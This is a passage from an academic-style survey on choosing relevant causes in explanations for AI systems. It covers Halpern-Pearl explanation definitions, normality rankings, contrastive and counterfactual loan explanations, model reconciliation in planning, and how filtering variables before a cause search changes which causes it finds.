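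Woodward also notes that the best intervention should depend on how easy a cause is to change as well as how common it is. Lightning and lit matches are both rare, but only the match is easy to control. He thinks it would be interesting to test whether ease of control affects which causes people select.

In another of Woodward's cases, a malnourished patient dies of an infection. Icard and colleagues' formula favors the infection, because any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. Doctors would probably also write the infection on the death certificate. But if this infection hadn't killed the patient, another might have. Strengthening the patient's immune system would be better than preventing every infection separately, so a public health researcher might cite the malnutrition. Woodward knows of no experiment on what people say in such cases. If most people would cite the infection,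 he thinks the goal of finding good interventions gives us a reason to change that practice. According to *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, scientists already select causes partly by how much control they have over the outcome.

### A theory built on communication

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, develop this idea into a general theory. In their theory, "E because C" is true only if C was an actual cause of E, by whichever definition of actual cause one prefers. They then rank the true answers by how much they help the listener. A listener has an epistemic state, with a probability for each situation in it, and a decision problem, which consists of the available actions and the reward for each action in each situation. The goodness of an explanation is

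goodness = expected reward after hearing it − expected reward without it

Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either one alone is enough. His own roof is thatched. Replacing it is worth 0 to him, while keeping it is worth −1 if thatch contributes to fires and +1 if it doesn't.

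In fact a fire needs both. Alice, who knows this, can say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each answer rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But after the first, keeping the roof is worth −1 in all three remaining possibilities, while after the second it would still pay off in one of them. Harding and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. If we set their parameter for this to 1, Bob keeps his dangerous roof 27% of the time after hearing about the thatch and 42% of the time after hearing about the drought. With no answer he keeps it 38% of the time, so the true answer about the drought is slightly worse than silence. (A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in every case, because thatch contributes to fires in three of the four original possibilities.)

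This theory answers Kitcher and Salmon's objection that van Fraassen's account lets anything explain anything. The stars did not cause Kennedy's death on that day, so an explanation that cites them is false whatever the listener wants. The theory also provides a way to rank real causes by context, which van Fraassen lacked. Van Fraassen quoted an example in which a physician attributes a death to multiple hemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. He took it to show that different contexts call for different relevance relations. Harding and colleagues think all four cite parts of the same causal model, and that we imagine a different audience for each, such as a jury for the barrister and engineers for the carriage-builder. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked whether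 the driver was distracted, describing the injuries would not help.

Gravity scores 0 here too, since the listener already knew about it. But a known cause can sometimes be worth citing. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If he asks Alice and she says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. Simplicity theory would score this answer 0, even though it tells Bob what to apologize for.

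The theory also applies to how many causes to name. If two roommates each drank some of Bob's milk and he wants to confront whoever did it, Alice should name both. Harding and colleagues penalize answers that are long or hard to understand, so a shorter answer can still score higher if the second name adds little.

They leave several difficulties for later work. Their examples assume that the speaker knows the true situation and wants only to help, which is not always true of a company explaining its own system. They also assume that the listener already has all the variables in mind. As they admit, an explanation is often most useful when it introduces a factor the listener had never considered, such as a spark from a chimney in Bob's case.

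One way to calculate the expected reward in practice is to simulate the listener. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to write directions to a treasure hidden in a maze-like map. A language model turned the directions into plans for a simulated agent. The researchers scored the directions by whether the agent found the treasure, how far it walked and how often it had to reinterpret them. They then gave directions to 150 people who could see only the area around them. These people took about 8 fewer steps on average than people without directions. Each improvement in the score, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved nearly 4 steps. The listener's goal was obvious in this study because the directions explained how to do something, but someone who asks why may have many different goals.

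### What if nothing can be done?

People also want explanations of events they can neither undo nor repeat. Sometimes they still have a decision to make, as a jury does about a death. But most people who ask why the dinosaurs died out have no decision to make, and they would still find the asteroid a better answer than gravity.

Harding and colleagues reply that a decision problem can be very abstract. If a speaker doesn't know why the listener is asking, they suggest imagining that the listener is playing a "manipulation game". The listener picks one variable, and all the background conditions are then set again at random. The listener scores a point if changing that variable would change whether the event happens. In this literature, the change doesn't have to be one a person could make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention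 is a suitable kind of outside cause and has no essential connection with human action.

If an outcome needs two causes, changing one makes a difference only when the other is present, so each cause's score is the probability that the other is present. For the lamp that needs both its rare switch (0.2) and its common one (0.8), the rare switch scores 0.8 and the common one 0.2. If either switch is enough, the scores are reversed. The game therefore reproduces the effect of normality without assuming that people care about normality itself. A variant in which the imagined situations stay close to what really happened gives Quillien and Lucas's formula.

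The game's scores also make sense for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Suppose the extinction needed both the asteroid and a food chain that depended on sunlight. The asteroid scores nearly 1 because food chains of this kind were always there, and the food chain scores nearly 0 because such impacts are extremely rare.

But this result depended only on the causal structure and the probabilities, as in the formulas based on normality, and not on the listener's needs. Curious people may have a goal too, namely an accurate picture of the past. But we can describe almost any interest as a decision problem in this way, so the description doesn't help us predict which causes they will find relevant. The theory makes its clearest predictions when we know the goal and the available actions in advance, as in the game show.

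### One refused loan, three listeners

An AI system's users often do have a decision to make. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, discuss how their goals should affect the counterfactual explanations they get. We can combine several of their examples into one case. A bank's system refuses a woman a loan, and a search finds three changes that would each have led to approval:

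- an income $10,000 higher
- an income $1,000 higher and a different gender
- an empty income field

| Listener | Goal | Most useful answer | Changes to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get a loan | The $10,000 | Realistic changes that she can make |
| Auditor | Find bias | The first two together | Realistic changes, including ones she can't make |
| Developer | Find weaknesses | The empty field | Any changes, even unrealistic ones |

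The applicant can't do much with the second answer if her only option is to apply again. The auditor can compare it with the first, and the two together suggest that the system demands a much higher income from women. The third answer describes an unrealistic application and might distract the auditor, but a developer testing the system's security needs to know that an empty field can get a loan approved. A developer trying to make the system fairer would need the same answers as the auditor, so a filter should depend on the user's goal, not their job title.

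Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also recommend choosing the measure of which change is smallest to suit the purpose. For the applicant, the measure could count the real steps needed, since changing occupation may require a new qualification. An auditor looking for a particular bias could heavily penalize changes to anything except the sensitive features. For security tests, they prefer measures that find tiny changes, even meaningless ones.

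Treating gender as irrelevant to the applicant assumes that she can only change her application. If she can complain or go to court, the second answer may be the most useful. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people in her position a right to a clear and meaningful explanation in some circumstances. A filter that keeps only features she can change would hide her grounds for a challenge.

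Even the $10,000 counterfactual is useful only if it is still true when she acts on it. The same paper points out that if she takes two years to raise her income, she will also be two years older, and the system may treat her differently. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2026) adds that partial explanations can lead people to misunderstand a model and act against their own interests. The expected reward therefore depends both on whether the counterfactual was true on the day of the decision and on what happens after the applicant follows the advice.

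An explanation may also answer a question the applicant didn't ask. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) distinguishes asking why a system made a decision from asking what would have to change for it to decide differently. Harding and colleagues observe that people who only want a recommendation can ask for one directly. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her even if she doesn't intend to apply again.

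Auditors' and developers' goals are easier to define. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a stated decision task. In one of their auditing tasks, a researcher tries to identify a bias in a model's training data and scores 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. In a debugging task, a developer chooses a revised model and is scored on its accuracy on new cases.

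Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from the model's inputs and prediction if the reasoner already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. In that situation, an explanation can help people only because they don't use all the information they have. An applicant, however, usually doesn't know how the bank's system works, so an explanation can tell her something new.

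Research on users' preferences suggests that closeness to the original case is a poor substitute for knowing what the listener can do. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that the counterfactuals people preferred matched those chosen for closeness only 64% of the time. This may be partly because users and designers disagree about how much effort a change takes. The researchers then built a two-stage model of how users choose, which predicted users' preferences with 84% accuracy.

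*From Facts to Foils* (2025) reports a study of explanations for automated homes. Ordinary causal explanations were simpler to read, while counterfactual ones showed people how to solve the problem. Which kind people preferred depended heavily on the situation, and the paper recommends that systems adapt the type of explanation to the user's context and goals. Both studies measured what people preferred, not whether the preferred explanations led to better decisions.

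## Can relevance be written into the definition of an explanation?

Harding and colleagues use a theory of causation to determine which answers are true, then rank the true ones by how much they help. Other researchers have tried to build relevance into the definition of an explanation, so that gravity never counts as an explanation of the broken bottle. Most of these definitions have to mention the listener, and they differ mainly in how much information about the listener they require.

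### Facts the listener already knows

For Halpern and Pearl, an explanation is a fact that the listener does not know for certain but that would be a cause of the event if true. In *Causes and Explanations*, they represent the listener's epistemic state as the set K of all contexts the listener considers possible. They assume at first that the listener knows the structural model M. Then X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold.

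- **EX1.** φ is true in every context in K, so the listener accepts that the event happened.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, it satisfies AC1 and AC2 for φ.
- **EX3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is false in some context in K and true in another.

Suppose someone finds the broken bottle and knows the equations, including the one with gravity, BS = G ∧ (SH ∨ BH). They think only Suzy threw a rock, only Billy did, or both did and Suzy's arrived first. The table shows how four candidate explanations fare in these three contexts.

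| Candidate | Only Suzy threw | Only Billy threw | Both threw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy threw | Cause | Not true | Cause | Explanation |
| Billy threw | Not true | Cause | True, but not a cause | Fails EX2 |
| Billy's rock hit | Not true | Cause | Not true | Explanation |
| There was gravity | Cause | Cause | Cause | Fails EX4 |

Gravity is the only candidate that is a cause in all three contexts, but it fails EX4 because it is present in every context the listener considers possible. Suzy's throw would fail for the same reason if the listener had watched her throw, and then none of the four candidates would be an explanation. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event may have no explanation for a particular listener.

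"Billy threw" is still a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that it was a cause, given that it is true. This probability is 1/2 if the three contexts are equally likely.

EX4 excludes a fact only if the listener is already completely certain of it. If a listener thinks there is a tiny chance that a forest burned in some other combustible gas, the presence of oxygen satisfies EX4 and becomes a very good partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a measure of explanatory power, which is the probability, judged before the listener learned of the fire, that the fact would cause the fire if it were true. If forests like this one burn on one day in a thousand, oxygen has a power of about 0.001, while a dropped match might have a power close to 1. A falling barometer has a power of 0 as an explanation of rain, however reliably it predicts rain, because it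 never causes rain.

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl had no rule for weighing one against the other.

### Known facts, unknown links

The basic definition provides no explanation for a listener who knows every fact but not how the facts connect. For example, someone may know that Mr. Johansson worked with asbestos without knowing that asbestos causes lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl extend the definition by letting K contain pairs of a model and a context. An explanation then consists of some causal information ψ, which rules out models, and a fact X = x. EX2 has to hold only in pairs where both are true.

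They apply this to paresis, the disease that only people with syphilis develop. A doctor who knows this can infer the syphilis from the paresis and needs no explanation. For someone who doesn't know how the disease arises, the explanation is that causal information together with the fact that the patient had syphilis.

The doctor's inference also works for gravity. In the bottle model, nothing shatters without gravity, so anyone who knows the equations can infer gravity from the broken glass. EX4 thus excludes gravity for every listener who knows the model, even one who had never thought about it. The same is true of any necessary condition for an outcome.

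The extension does not quite cover Mr. Johansson's case, even though Halpern and Pearl used that case to motivate including causal information. EX4 still requires the listener to be unsure of the fact X = x, but this listener already knows where Mr. Johansson worked, so the definition, read literally, gives the listener no explanation. Halpern and Pass instead represent uncertainty about the model with an extra exogenous variable that records which model is correct. If we give this variable an endogenous copy, so that explanations can mention it, "asbestos causes lung cancer" satisfies all the conditions by itself.

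Adding variables can also make explanations too easy to produce. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that the picture tube may be faulty, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for no known reason. If the model has no variable for the unknown reason, the missing picture may have no full explanation, but adding a variable called "inexplicable cause" provides one. They compare this to introducing gods to explain mysterious events, and to giving a cluster of symptoms a medical name.

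### The revised definition

Halpern later changed the conditions, and Halpern and Pass use the new version. An explanation must now be sufficient for the event, meaning that setting X to x makes φ true in every context in K. Wherever the explanation and the event both hold, at least one part of the explanation must also be part of a cause of the event. EX4 is now optional, and an explanation that fails it is still an explanation, but a trivial one.

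K may now include contexts in which the event does not happen, and these can provide a new reason to reject gravity as an explanation. If the listener considers it possible that nobody threw anything, K includes a context in which gravity is not enough to break the bottle. Suzy's throw is enough in every context in K, because the listener takes gravity for granted. If K contains only contexts in which the bottle breaks, gravity again counts as a trivial explanation.

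The results can still be surprising. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, the listener knows that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy also threw or, if he did, whose rock arrived first. "Suzy threw" is not an explanation, because Billy's rock may have done the damage. "Suzy and Billy both threw" counts as an explanation, even though Suzy may have thrown alone.

Halpern and Pass restate the new conditions for any framework that defines counterfactuals, including Lewis's, so the conditions no longer depend on structural models. Explanations can then contain beliefs, or alternatives such as "arson or lightning". Halpern and Pearl had excluded alternatives because a list of all the possible causes would have failed EX4, but the same list with one missing would have passed.

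### Normal and abnormal worlds

A filter can also be based on what is normal instead of what a listener knows. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) repairs what Halpern called a serious defect in the definition of causation by combining the definition with a theory of defaults. He and Christopher Hitchcock developed the idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013).

One approach adds a ranking of worlds to the structural model. A world assigns a value to every endogenous variable, and s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. As *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) explains, "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

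Condition AC2 requires a world in which the candidate cause is absent and the outcome does not occur. Halpern and Hitchcock reject any such world that is less normal than the actual one. They rank the remaining causes by comparing the most normal qualifying world for each.

Suppose only Suzy throws. If she hadn't, it would have been an ordinary day with an unbroken bottle, so her throw is a cause. Gravity is not a cause, because without it rocks and bottles would float, and that world is far less normal than the actual one. The ranking also distinguishes Jack from the Queen if a kept promise ranks as normal.

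Halpern and Pass describe another case where normality would help. Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code he doesn't know. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, his running away caused the explosion, because in some possible world he stays and happens to type the right code. A normality ranking could exclude that world because it is so abnormal. Halpern and Pass are still working out how to build normality into their general version.

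EX4 and the normality ranking both exclude gravity, but they differ on other facts. If the listener watched Suzy throw, EX4 excludes the throw and the ranking keeps it. If a barn burns down and the listener wrongly assumes that barns have sprinklers, "there were no sprinklers" is new information and can pass EX4. But most barns have no sprinklers, so the ranking may exclude it. EX4 suits a conversation with one person, while a normality ranking suits a written report for many readers who share norms.

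Halpern and Hitchcock also change the definition of cause, whereas Halpern and Pearl leave it alone and filter explanations. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, gravity would be missing from the list of causes even for an engineer who wants to know everything the breakage depended on.

The ranking can also give the wrong result for Suzy and Billy. Cancelling Suzy's throw saves the bottle only if Billy's rock still fails to hit it. In that world, Billy, a perfect thrower, misses a bottle with nothing in the way. If the modeler considers that world less normal than what happened, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause, although AC2 was designed to make it one.

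The ranking also doesn't fit the finding that people prefer the normal cause when either cause is enough. If either switch can light the lamp, only the pair of switches satisfies AC2 and AC3. Both switches then depend on the same cancelling world, in which both are off, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer the normal cause.

### Facts and foils

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) adds the alternative the listener had in mind. He distinguishes two kinds of question. "Why φ rather than ψ?" compares what happened with something that did not, called the foil. "Why φ here but ψ there?" compares two things that both happened, such as a system's answers to two different inputs.

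The answer to either question is a pair of values for the same variables, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. For a foil, Miller requires that

- X = x is at least part of a cause of φ,
- ψ did not happen,
- X = y would be at least part of a cause of ψ in some hypothetical situation,
- x and y differ for every variable in X, and
- X includes as many variables as these conditions allow.

The fourth condition is Lipton's Difference Condition. Miller turns such a pair into an explanation by adding versions of EX1 to EX4, so the listener must also be unsure about the facts in the pair.

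In his example, a program classifies pictures of small animals by their features. It calls one picture a bee, and the user asks why it didn't call it a fly.

| Animal | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

All five features cause the answer "bee", because changing any of them would change the output. Only the stinger and the number of wings would be different for a fly, so the explanation is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, rather than no stinger and two wings.

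The contrast doesn't always exclude gravity. If we ask why the bottle broke rather than staying whole, the hypothetical situation in the third condition can be one without gravity, so ⟨gravity, no gravity⟩ qualifies as a contrastive cause. We still have to use the listener's knowledge to exclude it. If we ask why this bottle broke but the one beside it didn't, gravity is excluded because it has the same value in both cases. A real comparison case therefore excludes more causes than an imagined one, which can take any values the variables allow.

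Miller's second kind of question also covers two versions of the same program. If a user asks why an updated system gives a different answer to the same input, the explanation can be a change in the equations.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found that Miller had inherited problems from the original EX1 to EX4. In one of their examples, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, and a match is enough if someone has also spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck. They don't know whether anyone dropped a match, but they do know that if someone did, there was benzine. The definitions give the following explanations of the fire. (The table leaves out "there was a fire", which some of them also allow as an explanation of itself.)

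| Definition | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Lightning and a match; lightning and no match; lightning and benzine; lightning and no benzine |
| Revised Halpern-Pearl | A match; lightning (trivial) |
| Borner | A match and benzine (possible); lightning (certain) |
| Miller | A match rather than none; no match rather than a match; benzine rather than none; no benzine rather than benzine |

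"Lightning and no match" meets the original conditions because it identifies cases in which lightning alone caused the fire. Miller's version keeps only the part about the match, so it allows the nonsensical answer that there was a fire rather than no fire because nobody dropped a match.

McAreavey and Liu repair this by basing Miller's definition on either the revised conditions or a set proposed by Borner. They prove that all three versions construct a contrastive explanation in the same way, by taking part of an explanation of what happened and part of an explanation of the foil, and keeping the variables on which the two differ. The contrastive definition therefore gives odd results whenever the underlying definition of explanation does.

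Borner thinks the revised Halpern-Pearl definition assumes too much about people's reasoning. It accepts "a match" as a complete explanation because the listener could work out that there was benzine, and Borner objects that such answers "confront human agents with riddles". This matters for any relevance filter, because one that removes everything the listener could deduce from the rest may remove the step they needed.

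### Explanations people can act on

Even a listener who knows nothing about a system may do something after hearing the explanation, and this can make the explanation false. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, therefore requires an explanation to state what the listener must leave alone. His example is a bank that approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

where savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 fails by 25,000. If we hold savings fixed, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. But savings grow with income, so just over 85,000 is really enough. An applicant who hears only the second figure might get the raise, spend the extra savings, and fail again, because 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 is only 210,000.

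In Beckers's definition, a counterfactual explanation specifies which values to change (here, the income), which variables must keep their actual values (the initial deposit), and which variables nobody may interfere with (the savings). The savings belong in the third group because they have to be free to grow, so holding them fixed would also make the advice fail.

He defines a sufficient explanation as a set of values that guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with certain variables. An actual cause lies between the two kinds. It is part of a good sufficient explanation, and replacing it with another value would not have made that explanation better. For example, a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. The fire is part of a sufficient explanation of why the building survived, but "there was no fire" would have been a better one because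 it does not rely on working sprinklers. The fire is therefore not an actual cause of the building's survival.

Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, the different kinds of sufficient explanation become equivalent, and so do the different kinds of counterfactual dependence. Many methods for explaining AI systems assume that inputs don't affect each other, although this is rarely true.

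In the bottle example, gravity passes Beckers's tests. The throw guarantees a broken bottle only if there is gravity, and removing gravity changes the outcome. His definitions filter out misleading advice, but they contain nothing about what the listener knows or finds normal.

### Correcting the listener's model

Researchers in automated planning start from the listener's whole model of a problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that planning systems had usually justified a plan using their own model, which may differ from the user's. They proposed that a system should suggest changes to the user's model that make the plan optimal in that model too.

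Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. A robot chooses a plan π that is optimal in its own model. If the person's model is M_H, an explanation is a set of corrections E such that

C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E)

and the system looks for the smallest such set. Suppose a delivery robot crosses the yard, which is 35 meters, and a person wonders why it didn't take the 20-meter route through the hall. The hall has two doors, and both are locked. "The first door is locked" is enough to make the yard the best route in the person's model. The robot may also have information about a broken lift and a wet floor, but this would not help. It would not mention gravity either, because the person's model already includes it.

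The method can correct beliefs about how things work as well as beliefs about particular facts. It also handles contrast without requiring the person to specify a foil. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, points out that the plan has to be optimal in the corrected model. It must therefore be at least as good as any alternative the person had in mind.

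There can be more than one smallest correction. "The second door is locked" would work just as well for the robot. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently, so a system needs another way to choose between them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method treats people as perfectly rational, though studies have found its explanations useful in many situations. A perfectly rational person would see immediately that the yard is now the best route, but someone facing a complicated plan may need more help.

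A system can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan closer to what the person expects, even if that plan is less efficient. The robot can't do this because the doors are locked.

### Solving the listener's puzzle

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, require less than a complete model of the listener. They assume that people ask why an outcome occurred when their beliefs did not lead them to expect it. They call the resulting problem the listener's conundrum, and an adequate explanation has to solve it.

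In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000. She may have been mistaken about a factor she knew was important, for example by thinking €50,000 was enough. The explanation must then include a counterfactual that changes this factor, such as "if your income had been €100,000, you would have got the loan". Or her beliefs may have been incomplete because she thought only about income when the bank also considered something else. The explanation must then include a counterfactual that changes what she overlooked.

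Asher and colleagues also require an explanation to be fair. The counterfactual about income could be true even if the bank would have lent the woman the money on her actual salary if she had been a man. The bank could hide this by citing only her income. They therefore require the explanation to reveal every prejudicial factor that would have changed the decision, whether or not the listener suspected it. This requirement overrides relevance in the narrow sense, because an explanation might solve her puzzle about the income without revealing those factors.

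They also study how hard it is for the applicant to get such an explanation from an uncooperative bank, and find that the difficulty depends on what she is allowed to ask.

| What the applicant may do | How long the search can take |
|---|---|
| Ask for another counterfactual, which the bank chooses | Exponentially many steps in the worst case |
| Ask what would happen if particular features changed | As hard as a class of search problems with no known fast general solution |
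| State which features she thinks settle the decision, and have the bank correct or complete her list | A number of steps proportional to the size of the explanation |

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations of changes, and a bank that chooses what to reveal can reveal the useful ones last. The third option is much faster because the applicant's belief directs the search. But it works only because the rules require the bank to correct her truthfully.

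### Where does the information about the listener come from?

All the definitions that exclude gravity rely on a reason somebody has already supplied. Halpern and Pearl take the set K as given, and gravity fails EX4 only if the modeler has put it in every context or made it a necessary condition in the equations. The system's explanations will include things people already know if K contains too little knowledge, and will omit something they needed, with no sign of the error, if K contains too much.

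Norms are no easier to obtain. The bottle model with gravity has six yes-or-no variables, so there are 64 worlds to rank. In a companion paper, Halpern and Hitchcock describe how to generate a ranking from statements about which values are typical, but somebody still has to provide those statements. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, they argue that people can defend and criticize a choice of norms on rational grounds. This responds to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't provide a method that a program could use to choose norms.

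Model reconciliation needs the most information. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method assumed the system knows the user's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* acknowledges that such models are hard to acquire for planning tasks and that a system has to learn them. Beckers doesn't need a model of the listener's beliefs, but he assumes perfect knowledge of how the inputs affect one another in the world, which is also rare.

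A foil is much easier to get, since a user can supply one by asking "why not a fly?". The user's puzzle is somewhere in between in difficulty, because people may not know which of their beliefs was wrong. Asher and colleagues left finding the puzzle to future work, but their third kind of conversation suggests that the system could ask users what they think determined the decision, then begin with the first thing they got wrong.

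## Should causes be filtered before or after the search?

A system that has good information about its listener still has to decide when to use it. It can remove irrelevant variables before it looks for causes, build relevance into the search, or find all the causes and then discard the irrelevant ones. Reyd and colleagues suggested filtering either before or after the search but did not say which is better. They did warn against using their algorithms for explanations without a filter. The order doesn't affect the answer for gravity, but for other variables it can change whether Billy shares the blame for a bottle that Suzy broke.

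### Why the order affects the cost

An exhaustive search for Halpern-Pearl causes has to try every possible intervention. A two-valued variable offers three options, because the search can change it, hold it at its actual value as part of the witness, or leave it alone. So n such variables allow 3ⁿ interventions, and a variable with d values multiplies the total by d + 1. The four variables ST, BT, SH and BH in the bottle model allow 81 interventions, but 20 two-valued variables allow about 3.5 billion. If simulating each intervention takes one millisecond, trying them all for 20 variables takes about 40 days.

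Each two-valued variable removed before the search divides this number by three. Removing ten of the 20 leaves 59,049 interventions, which take about a minute. Filtering after the search saves none of this time. This is a strong argument for filtering first if the search is exhaustive, but a good search can skip most interventions.

### How Reyd and colleagues search for causes

Their basic algorithm is a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of promising options at each step. It uses two functions. The oracle runs the model under an intervention and checks whether the outcome still happens. The heuristic estimates how close an unsuccessful intervention came to preventing the outcome. The oracle can be a simulation, so the algorithm can run without the equations.

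In the bottle example, the heuristic counts the variables that equal 1 and ranks lower counts as better, because the bottle survives only if SH and BH are both 0. The search starts by changing one variable at a time.

| Change | ST, BT, SH, BH afterwards | Bottle shatters? | Variables equal to 1 | Variables that differ from what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy does not throw | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
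| Billy does not throw | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Suzy's rock misses | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Billy's rock hits | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 4 | 1 |

None of these changes saves the bottle. If the beam has room for three, the algorithm drops the last one, which has the worst count. It extends each of the others by one more variable, which it either changes or holds at its actual value. Four of the resulting pairs save the bottle:

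- Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0.
- Suzy's rock misses, and BH stays at 0.
- Neither of them throws.
- Suzy's rock misses, and Billy does not throw.

In each pair, the variables that the algorithm changed are the candidate cause, and any variable it held fixed is the witness. The pairs that hold BH fixed give the causes {ST} and {SH}. The others give {ST, BT} and {SH, BT}, which the algorithm discards because each contains a smaller cause. It then tries larger combinations, skipping any that contain a cause it has already found, and finds nothing new. On a set of small random models, an exact version of the search typically needed 1,342 model runs with this skipping and 13,464 without it.

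Reyd and colleagues also built a variant called Iterative Sub-instance Identification (ISI), which uses the causal graph, a record of which variables directly affect which others. ISI works backwards from the outcome:

1. It starts with the variables that directly affect the bottle, SH and BH, and finds the cause {SH} with BH as the witness.
2. It replaces SH with the variable that directly affects it, ST, and keeps BH in the witness.
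3. It finds the cause {ST}. No other variable in the model affects ST, so it stops.

ISI never tests Billy's throw, because the throw could affect the bottle only through BH, and BH is not part of any cause. ISI needed 4 runs of the model, while the beam search with an unlimited beam needed 33.

The main test was a model of a computer attack, in which several attackers try to steal or decrypt a master key. With ten attackers, the model has 112 variables besides the outcome, which allow about 10⁵³ interventions. ISI found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds with about 60,000 runs. The basic beam search did much worse on the larger models. With five attackers, ISI scored up to 90 points higher, out of 100, on how well its list of causes matched the correct list.

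This model suits ISI because each cause involves only one or two attackers. Reyd and colleagues therefore also tested 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables each. Exact versions of both algorithms found every cause. ISI needed a median of 938 runs, and the beam search needed 1,342. The beam search needed fewer runs than ISI when all the causes were single variables.

### What can go wrong when the filter comes first

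Filtering out a variable before the search can change which causes the search finds. BH records whether Billy's rock hit the intact bottle. That never happened, and someone who asks why the bottle broke probably wants to hear about something that did. Suppose a filter therefore hides BH from the search, although the simulation still computes it. Cancelling Suzy's throw now lets Billy's rock hit the bottle, because the search can't hold BH at 0. The search can save the bottle only by cancelling Billy's throw as well. It returns {ST, BT} and {SH, BT}, so Billy's throw becomes part of every cause.

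The table shows what other filters would do to an exhaustive search of the bottle model with gravity (G) included.

| What the filter does | Causes the search returns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {ST}, {SH}, {G} |
| Removes gravity | {ST}, {SH} |
| Removes Billy's throw (BT) | {ST}, {SH}, {G} |
| Removes Billy's hit (BH) | {ST, BT}, {SH, BT}, {G} |
| Removes gravity and lets the search hold BH but not change it | {ST}, {SH} |

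It is safe to remove Billy's throw but not his hit (BH), which never happened. Holding a variable fixed in the witness matters only if the intervention would otherwise change it. No other variable in the model affects gravity or Billy's throw, so holding either fixed does nothing. But BH changes from 0 to 1 when Suzy doesn't throw, so holding it at 0 can matter.

The same problem arises in the attack model. In one example from Reyd and colleagues, attacker 2 decrypts the key. Attacker 3 also has everything needed to decrypt it but comes later in the order, so never does. The search identifies attacker 2's decryption as a cause by holding attacker 3's decryption at 0. If a filter removed that variable because the event never happened, attacker 2's decryption would be a cause only in combination with another fact, such as attacker 3 having the passphrase. An investigator would then read that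 attacker 3 helped cause the breach.

Removing a variable that nothing else in the model affects never changes the verdict on causes that don't include it. But it can eliminate joint causes. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a forest fire, the only cause is the pair. A filter that removes the lightning leaves only the match, which fails the test by itself, so the search returns nothing.

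A compromise for doubtful variables, shown in the last row of the table, is to let the search use them as witnesses but not as causes. An exhaustive search then returns exactly the causes that don't include those variables, the same result as filtering afterwards. This saves less time than removing the variables, because the search can still either use each one as a witness or leave it out. With 20 two-valued variables, restricting 12 of them reduces the number of interventions from 3.5 billion to 27 million, whereas removing them would leave 6,561.

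Reyd and colleagues did not test relevance filters, but they tested ISI on their random models with a faulty causal graph. They changed what the graph showed and left the equations alone.

| Change to the graph | Models solved completely | Median runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 938 |
| One false parent added to each variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Two false parents added to each variable | 100% | 2,342 |
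| Up to one real parent removed from each variable | 40% | 256 |
| Up to two real parents removed from each variable | 14% | 58 |

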